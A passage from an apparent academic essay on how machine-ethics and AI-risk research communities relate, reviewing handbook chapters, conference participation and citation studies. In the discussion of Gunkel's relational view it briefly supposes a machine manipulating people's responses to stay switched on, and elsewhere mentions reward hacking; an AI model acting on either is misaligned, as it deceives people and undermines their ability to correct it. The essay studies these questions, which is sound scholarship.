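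The last section of his chapter, "The Race toward Superintelligence", has a heading that links externalities to existential risk. A company can expect to profit from risking a catastrophe, even if nobody there is malicious or careless, when others would bear most of the harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company expects to make $100 billion by being first to release a very powerful system, and that there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $50 trillion. The expected harm is $500 billion. If the company would lose only $1 trillion in the catastrophe, its expected loss is $10 billion, so it comes out $90 billion ahead in expectation while the world as a whole is $400 billion worse off.

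Economists usually deal with externalities through taxes or liability. Liability would not work here, because nobody could sue after an extinction, and a tax would need a government with authority over every competitor. Korinek's main proposal, to steer technological progress in advance, is better suited to the problem. Progress could be steered, for instance, towards AI that complements human workers instead of replacing them, and he returns to steering in the section on superintelligence.

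Another heading in the same section refers to the "economic viability of humans". The index places "Malthusian world" there, meaning a world where population grows until workers earn barely enough to survive. The worry is roughly that machines could multiply much faster than people and do the same work for less than it costs to feed someone. People who owned no machines would then have nothing to sell that would pay for their food, even if the machines were not hostile to them.

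Korinek is the only author in the Handbook who gives superintelligence a section of several pages. He analyses bias and existential risk with the same concept, so a reader who cares about one has a reason to take an interest in the other. Liao's introduction could have done the same but apparently did not. However, Korinek's abstract covers only the labour market, bias, manipulation and autonomy, so a reader who browsed the abstracts would not know that the section existed. Korinek also spoke at Dubber's centre in the month of the workshop, but the title of his talk, *Economic and Ethical Perspectives on the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (Korinek, 2019), does not mention superintelligence either.

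### Ethics as support for trust

In *Perspectives on Ethics of AI: Computer Science*, Kuipers (2020) defined ethics as a set of beliefs that a society passes on to its members to encourage positive-sum interactions, such as trade, and discourage negative-sum ones, such as theft. Theft is negative-sum because the victim usually loses more than the thief gains. People who cooperate make themselves vulnerable, so they need to trust one another. For example, drivers trust a painted stripe to separate them from oncoming traffic, and in return they stay on their own side even when it is congested.

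Kuipers thinks robots and large corporations increasingly act as members of society, and that they too should have to show they are trustworthy. He suggests people should be able to count on a robot never to harm a human being deliberately, and to be no more likely to cause accidental harm than a skilled and alert person in the same situation. He thinks a self-driving car should recognise the earlier decision that would have kept it out of a dilemma, such as slowing down before a blind corner, and he has little interest in which of two groups it should hit when it cannot avoid both. AI risk researchers similarly advise acting early on superintelligence, since there may be no good options left once a machine is out of control.

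He is wary of machines that simply maximise their own utility, because of cases like the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two farmers each have a robot that can help to clear a shared ditch. If both robots work, each farmer gains 3 points. If only one works, its owner gets 0 and the other farmer gets 5. If neither works, each gets 1. Whatever the other robot does, a robot earns more for its owner by not working (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Neither robot therefore works, and each farmer gets 1 point when both could have had 3.

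In the next paragraph, Kuipers discusses value alignment, which he describes as the problem of defining utility functions that lead to decisions like those humans make. He presents cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Russell's game in which a robot is unsure what its human partner wants, as a proposed solution. He says the method is meant to prevent even a very powerful robot from causing a catastrophe by optimising a badly chosen function, but he doesn't say whether he thinks it would work.

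The ditch example shows that aligning a robot with an individual is not enough. Even if each robot knew exactly what its owner wanted and acted on it, both would shirk if the farmers cared only about their own crops. Kuipers mentions a partial remedy from the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and his colleagues, in which a robot deliberately makes a move that looks bad for itself. The other player is supposed to take this as an offer to cooperate and feel obliged to return the favour.

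Kuipers calls ethical behaviour "nonobvious self-interest", because individuals benefit when their society does well. This account is weak when applied to superintelligence, because a machine that needed nothing from people would have no such interest. Railton's hope that machines will value humans as partners has the same problem.

In his notes to the paragraph on alignment, Kuipers, a machine ethicist, cites three works by AI risk researchers: a paper on research priorities by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark, the paper that introduced the cooperative game, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The index does not show these citations. However, the chapter has more than 50 notes, and its list of ten works for further reading includes *Moral machines* but nothing on AI risk. Kuipers later gave the subject more space, spending the second half of a 2022 essay, *Trust and Cooperation*, on whether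 a society's dependence on trust exposes it to existential threats, because both humans and AIs have to make decisions with simplified models.

### Robots without ethics of their own

In *A human-centered approach to AI ethics*, Chrisley (2020) disagreed with the basic aim of machine ethics. He accepted that robots have cognitive states but denied that they have welfare or bear responsibility, and he wanted people to stop designing them "as if they were human ethical deliberators". He had given a talk titled "Against Ethical Robots" at Stanford two months before the Handbook came out (Stanford HAI, *HAI Weekly Seminar with Ron Chrisley*, 2020).

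Judging by the index, Chrisley's main target is the explicit ethical agent that Moor recommended, and one of his examples is a robot that cares for the elderly. The Andersons' prototype for elder care is similar. Under Chrisley's approach, the designers would ask what they and the care home owe the patient, then build the robot that best helps them provide it. That robot might behave just as the Andersons' does, but nobody would say it had weighed the patient's autonomy against the risk of harm, and nobody could blame it if the patient came to harm.

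Chrisley's approach also explains how violence against a robot can be wrong even though the robot cannot be harmed. He discusses hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that vandals destroyed in Philadelphia in 2015. The attack might have been wrong because of what it did to the people who had built the robot or grown fond of it, or because of what it revealed about the attackers.

Kuipers, two chapters earlier, treats robots as members of society who need ethical knowledge, so the Handbook contains a disagreement about machine ethics. AI risk researchers could draw on both sides. Russell's robot is supposed to have no aims beyond its owner's, which fits Chrisley's view that the ethics should stay with people. But Chrisley's approach works best when designers can foresee what a machine will do and correct it. Allen, Wallach and Smit based their case for machine ethics on the difficulty of doing that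 with complex machines, and it would be much harder with a superintelligence.

Gunkel (2020), in *Perspectives on Ethics of AI: Philosophy*, wrote about what people owe to machines. The usual method is to decide which properties give something moral standing, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and then check whether a machine has them. Gunkel calls this the default setting and associates much current work in machine ethics with it. He objects that philosophers disagree about which properties matter and how to define them, and that nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly. He mentions Wallach and Allen at the end of these objections.

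Gunkel prefers a "relational turn", which draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. On this view, people respond to others before they know what the others are like inside, and moral standing depends on that response. Soldiers who grow attached to a bomb-disposal robot, for instance, treat it as more than equipment. In *A Friendly Critique of Levinasian Machine Ethics*, Gamez sympathised with the project but thought that a version faithful enough to Levinas to succeed would have undesirable consequences in an economy built on surveillance. The view also raises a concern for AI risk researchers, because if standing depends on the response a machine evokes, a company could design a machine to evoke it, and a clever machine with the goal of staying switched on could learn to evoke it by itself.

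The index has no entries for superintelligence or existential risk in Gunkel's chapter, so a reader who consulted the Handbook for the philosophical perspective on AI would probably not learn about the orthogonality thesis.

### A gap or a reasonable choice?

The Handbook is mostly about harm, much of it serious, that institutions were already doing with computers. Kuipers, for example, cites a report that a Michigan unemployment agency had made 20,000 false accusations of fraud. Other chapters cover accountability, transparency, consent, race and gender, and criminal law, including most of the subjects that Symons found missing from the Liao volume. AI risk researchers also had other places to publish. The same press was about to bring out Liao's book, which had three chapters by them, and the two books together gave a fairly complete picture.

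This defence would be stronger if the editors had kept to existing institutions. But chapters 15 to 17 are about whether an AI could have moral rights, whether people could merge with one, and whether sentient AIs would be persons. They fill 54 pages (289–342), and all three depend on machines that did not exist. The editors also described the Handbook as closer to "forward-facing" than to a review of existing literature. It is hard to see why such a book should include chapters on the rights of future machines but not one on whether people could control them.

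The omission matters more because the Handbook influences students. Dubber's students compiled an accompanying annotated bibliography, which had over 800 sources when the book came out and more than 900 by June 2022, according to C4eJ, the centre's online journal. The bibliography follows the Handbook's table of contents, so it has no section on AI risk. C4eJ's *Chapter 22. Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, the list for Kuipers's chapter, includes a work on artificial moral agents that lack free will and a study of how guilty shoppers feel when dealing with a machine. A work on alignment would have to go in a list like this one or under another topic. Counting the AI risk works among the 900 would show how far the students made up for the missing chapter.

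Other surveys of the field included topics from both groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a single article that appeared the same year, has a section on machine ethics and another on superintelligence. *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics* (2023), which Véliz edited, includes value alignment and existential risk among its 37 topics, though its subject is wider than AI.

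The editors have not published a list of the people they invited, so they may have asked an AI risk researcher who declined. Either way, this left a gap that one more chapter could have filled, and the Handbook's chapters average only about 19 pages.

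## Have later authors cited across the two communities?

Some later authors cite both machine ethicists and AI risk researchers, but they seldom cite the 2018 and 2020 books. They mostly cite the contributors' other publications, and two of the works they cite most often were published before the New York conference.

### Repeat contributors

Twenty people took part in more than one of the four conferences and books, as speakers, panellists or chapter authors. Nobody took part in all four.

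| People | Group | NYU conference | Yampolskiy collection | Liao volume | Handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, Yudkowsky | AI risk | Yes | Reprints only | Yes | No |
| Rossi | Machine ethics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Schneider | Neither | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loreggia, Mattei, Venable | Rossi's co-authors | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Max Tegmark | AI risk | Yes | Reprint only | No | No |
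| Dignum | Machine ethics | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Basl | Neither | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Russell | AI risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Petersen | Neither in 2016, AI risk by 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Wallach | Machine ethics | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Asaro, Devlin, Garza, Liao, Railton, Schwitzgebel, Wolfram | Neither | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Half of the twenty people appear only at the conference and in the Liao volume, which grew out of the conference, so the two appearances are hardly independent. The reprints of work by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark are weak evidence of any new contact. Only Schneider and the four members of Rossi's team wrote new chapters for two of the books.

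The Yampolskiy collection and the Handbook share no authors. The three people who connect the Handbook to the conference or the Liao volume are Schneider, Dignum and John Basl. Basl, a philosopher, spoke on moral status in 2016 and co-wrote the Handbook's chapter on whether an AI could hold moral rights. Of the three, only Dignum belongs to either group.

Rossi shared a platform with Bostrom and Yudkowsky three times, more often than any other machine ethicist did with an AI risk researcher. This is good evidence that several organisers and editors found her work relevant, but it doesn't show that she and the other two read each other's work. Her reference lists would be a good place to test whether sharing a platform leads to citation. If it does, they should contain more AI risk research after 2016 than before. Even a clear increase would be hard to interpret, because she had other ways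 to meet AI risk researchers.

### What a citation count would have to separate

For several of these chapters, citation counts would be a misleading measure of influence unless somebody checked which version each citing author meant.

Taylor and colleagues used the same title for their 2016 MIRI report and their 2020 chapter in Liao's book. A 2018 paper that cites this title must be citing the report, and a 2022 paper may well be too. If a database merges the two versions, citations of the report will be counted as citations of the chapter. Someone would have to check the publisher and page numbers in each citing paper's reference list to tell them apart.

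By contrast, a citation count for Russell's chapter alone would make his influence look far too small, because he published a whole book on the subject, *Human Compatible*, in 2019. Rossi's team described closely related methods in two chapters and several papers, so their citations are also divided among several works. Citations of Wallach and Vallor's chapter are the easiest to count. The chapter grew out of a talk, has its own title, and is dated 1 September 2020 in the University of Edinburgh's record, so anyone who cites it is almost certainly citing the Liao volume.

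The citing works would then need to be sorted by field. If 50 works cited Wallach and Vallor but philosophers interested in virtue had written 45 of them, the chapter would have had many readers but connected few of them to alignment research. The sorting would also need to separate works that use the chapter's argument from those that only mention it in a long list. Nobody seems to have published a count that makes these distinctions, so the overall reach of the chapters is unknown.

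### Authors who drew on both literatures

Reference lists are more informative when the writer set out to cover both fields, and so had more reason than most people to cite the three books. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, drew on both groups in his 2020 article on values and alignment, and again with Ghazavi in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*. The machine ethicists Vishwanath and Slavkovik compared the fields in 2025, and Stenseke completed his thesis on machine ethics in the same year.

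All four works cite Wallach and Allen's *Moral machines*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*. Wallach, Bostrom and Russell also wrote chapters for Liao's book, but the same reference lists don't include those chapters. Vishwanath and Slavkovik cite no chapter from any of the three edited books, and Stenseke's general reference list has none by a machine ethicist or an AI risk researcher. Someone who already has a book by Bostrom or Russell may see little reason to look up a chapter.

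Gabriel could hardly have cited the Liao volume, because the journal accepted his article on 26 August 2020, before the book came out. He cited one chapter from the Yampolskiy collection, Prasad's on social choice.

Gabriel drew on that chapter in discussing how to choose principles for AI fairly when people disagree about morality. He considered three approaches. People could look for principles that different cultures already endorse, such as human rights. They could ask what everyone would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Or they could combine everyone's views through social choice, and Gabriel quoted Prasad's claim that disagreement about ethical values makes social choice necessary.

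Gabriel then distinguished a machine that continually adds up people's preferences from a vote on the principles themselves. For the vote, he borrowed Prasad's idea of tiers. People might delegate the rules for low-level goals, but the "constitution" that sets an AI's fundamental goals would need stronger endorsement. Trazzi had complained that Prasad's chapter did not address safety in particular, but Gabriel, who worked at a leading AI company, found it useful.

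Right after the quotation from Prasad, Gabriel wrote that the bottom-up approach to AI ethics may need collective decisions too, citing *Moral machines* and a 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach. He had already quoted the 2005 paper near the start of the article. There he explained why alignment matters with an argument machine ethicists had made for their own field, that machines increasingly act too fast for people to judge whether each action is ethical, so they need to act well without constant supervision.

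Gabriel also found a philosophical use for Taylor's quantilizer. Many learning systems maximise a reward, which suits utilitarianism, but some moral theories require only that people have enough of certain goods. Because a quantilizer does not have to choose the very best option, he suggested it as a possible way to build a machine that "satisfices". He used this to argue against the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load any values they like later. If some ways of building AI suit some moral theories better than others, engineers and philosophers need to work on the problem together.

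Gabriel cited Taylor's workshop paper for the quantilizer. He also cited Bostrom and Yudkowsky's essay on the ethics of AI and Soares's paper on value learning. Yampolskiy had reprinted both in the book that includes Prasad's chapter, but Gabriel cited the essay from the 2014 Cambridge handbook and the paper as a MIRI report.

In 2021, Gabriel and Ghazavi organised their account of alignment strategies around Wallach and Allen's distinction between top-down and bottom-up design. They classed inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind much of Russell's work, as bottom-up, much as Wallach had done in his first conversation with Russell. By then a handbook could present this as an ordinary classification, although Gabriel and Ghazavi took the two categories from works that Wallach and Allen had published by 2009.

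They did not cite two other relevant chapters. They recommended value sensitive design and cited its founders, but not Umbrello and De Bellis, who had applied the method to intelligent agents in the same book as Prasad's chapter. They also argued that people can sensibly ask whether an AI is compassionate, meaning that it has a lasting disposition and hasn't just done a few kind acts. They cited Hursthouse for this idea of virtue, but not Wallach and Vallor's chapter on virtue in machines, which had not been out for long.

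Vishwanath and Slavkovik cited in the other direction, from machine ethics to alignment. By a simple count, nine of their 45 references are to work on alignment or AI risk. Some of that work is technical, including a paper on reward hacking, in which a machine gets a high score without doing what people wanted. They also adopted alignment researchers' account of alignment's history, which starts with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine. That account makes alignment decades older than machine ethics, whereas Wallach remembered machine ethics as the older field.

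They called the connection between alignment research and ethics "rather weak", however, because alignment researchers mostly look for agreement among people and make little use of moral theory. They thought human consensus was not enough, partly because someone has to decide which groups to include, and partly because values change faster than engineers can retrain a model. They suggested adding norms expressed in logic, or letting machines work out ethics from their surroundings.

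Prasad's chapter may have reached them indirectly. They listed a democratic process among Gabriel's proposals, and Gabriel drew partly on Prasad for that proposal. They also described a review by Shen and colleagues that favours social choice as a basis for aligning AI with many different groups. But Gabriel cited several other writers on voting, so he might have included the democratic option without Prasad's chapter.

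Stenseke treats AI safety as a neighbouring field. He says safety researchers try to prevent misuse and harmful outcomes, while he is interested in machines that have "some form of niceness built into them". He cites Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Häggström's *Here Be Dragons*, and the books by Bostrom and Russell. Bostrom, Tegmark and Häggström all have chapters in the Yampolskiy collection, but Stenseke again cites their books and not those chapters. Stenseke thanks Häggström among the people he met along the way, so his interest in AI risk may come partly from conversation.

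Only some of these references are strictly cross-citations. Gabriel had published little in either field before 2020, so his 2020 article doesn't count. Vishwanath, Slavkovik and Stenseke are machine ethicists, so their references to Bostrom and Russell count. Gabriel and Ghazavi's references to Wallach and Allen count if Gabriel's 2020 article made him an alignment researcher.

### How separate are the fields as a whole?

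Four works are too few to show how often the two communities cite each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied thousands of papers, but they measured co-authorship rather than citations. By "ethics" they also meant mainly research on fairness, accountability and transparency, which is a different part of AI ethics from machine ethics.

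They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model reject irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list, so 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. They classified each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers, and built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

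In that network, 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same group. If authors in two groups of roughly equal size chose their collaborators at random, the figure would be about 50%, so the separation is large.

The figure seems to leave out an important group, however. Just over half of the authors in the network, 2,328 people, are mixed. Roytburg and Miller report that safety researchers collaborated within their group 73.5% of the time and ethics researchers 68.2%. For every 100 collaborations across the line, this gives about 277 between safety researchers and 214 between ethics researchers. The overall share is then:

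(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 0.831

The published figure allows for only two groups. Collaborations with mixed authors are apparently either left out of the calculation or assigned to one side. Researchers who write about both reward hacking and racial bias are the sort of people who might connect the fields, but the main result gives little information about them.

Roytburg and Miller also linked papers that shared an author. Only 46.5% of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers, and more than half led to ethics papers. A fair number of people therefore publish in both fields, though their colleagues seldom do.

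Their claim that the connection is fragile is less convincing. They found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups. The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so the concentration is only slightly greater than one would expect without any divide. A few prolific people link most of this network, whatever their colleagues work on.

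The number of steps between two authors through co-written papers is a better sign of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The difference is real, but less dramatic than "schism", the word Roytburg and Miller use, suggests.

The study has limited relevance to machine ethicists. They publish much of their work in journals, which Roytburg and Miller left out. "Autonomous systems" is also one of the safety keywords, so a conference paper about moral reasoning in autonomous vehicles might count as safety research. Roytburg and Miller describe Bostrom and Yudkowsky as the founders of AI safety but do not cite Wallach, Allen, Moor or the Andersons.

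The arguments between the groups are different too. According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers complain that talk of unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, and engineers complain that demands for justice are too vague to build into a system. Machine ethicists have tried to build ethics into systems since the 2000s, so the engineers' complaint does not fit them very well. The split between safety and ethics that people discuss today is usually a dispute in which machine ethics has only a small part.

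Roytburg and Miller want joint conference tracks, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. Writing together requires much more of people than appearing on the same programme. Their data begin in 2020, so they cannot show whether the fields were closer or further apart before the conference and the books.

### Did the books cause any of these links?

The contributors had other chances to meet. Several of them attended the Future of Life Institute's meeting at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, three months after the New York conference. Wallach and Russell were also working together through the Hastings Center workshops. If Rossi had begun to cite Russell in 2018, any of these events might have been the reason.

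The Asilomar meeting also produced a list of principles that was easy to cite, and Gabriel quotes the one about aligning the goals of highly autonomous systems with human values. The New York conference produced no joint statement, and its book took four years to come out.

An argument that appears in both Gabriel's article and Wallach and Vallor's chapter is even harder to trace. Gabriel wrote that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people could be mistaken. Wallach and Vallor's objection to learning values by observation is very similar, and the two works came out within weeks of each other. Gabriel thanks Vallor for her advice and cites her 2016 book on technology and virtue. Either may have got the point from the other, or both may have relied on the distinction between facts and values, which philosophers have discussed since Hume. Gabriel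 also thanks Bostrom and an audience at Russell's research centre in Berkeley. These acknowledgements show that he had contact with three contributors to Liao's book, but that contact did not depend on the book.

Changes in AI may explain later citations between the two communities better than any meeting does. Vishwanath and Slavkovik report that machine ethicists have used much more machine learning since about 2020, including reinforcement learning and large language models. Alignment researchers use the same methods, so both groups now run into the same problems and have reason to read the same papers. Vishwanath and Slavkovik name Delphi, a system trained to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States, as work that claims to belong to both fields. Researchers could have built Delphi without any of the meetings between the two communities.

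A comparison group would help to separate these causes. Suppose that 2% of contributors' references were to the other group before a book came out and 5% were afterwards, while the share among similar researchers who were not in the book rose from 2% to 4%. The general trend would account for two of the three extra percentage points, and the book for at most one. Even that point might exist because the editor chose contributors who were already becoming interested in the other field.

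Such a test would not work well here because only three machine ethicists and four AI risk researchers spoke in New York, not counting Petersen, who had not yet published on superintelligence. All seven except Dignum and Tegmark went on to write for Liao's book, so the test would compare five speakers who wrote for the book with just one machine ethicist and one AI risk researcher who did not.

Testimony from researchers would be more useful. Railton thanked people he had talked to at the conference, and Wallach traced a joint project to his conversation with Russell, but no machine ethicist or AI risk researcher seems to have said that the New York conference or one of the three books led them to read the other group's work.
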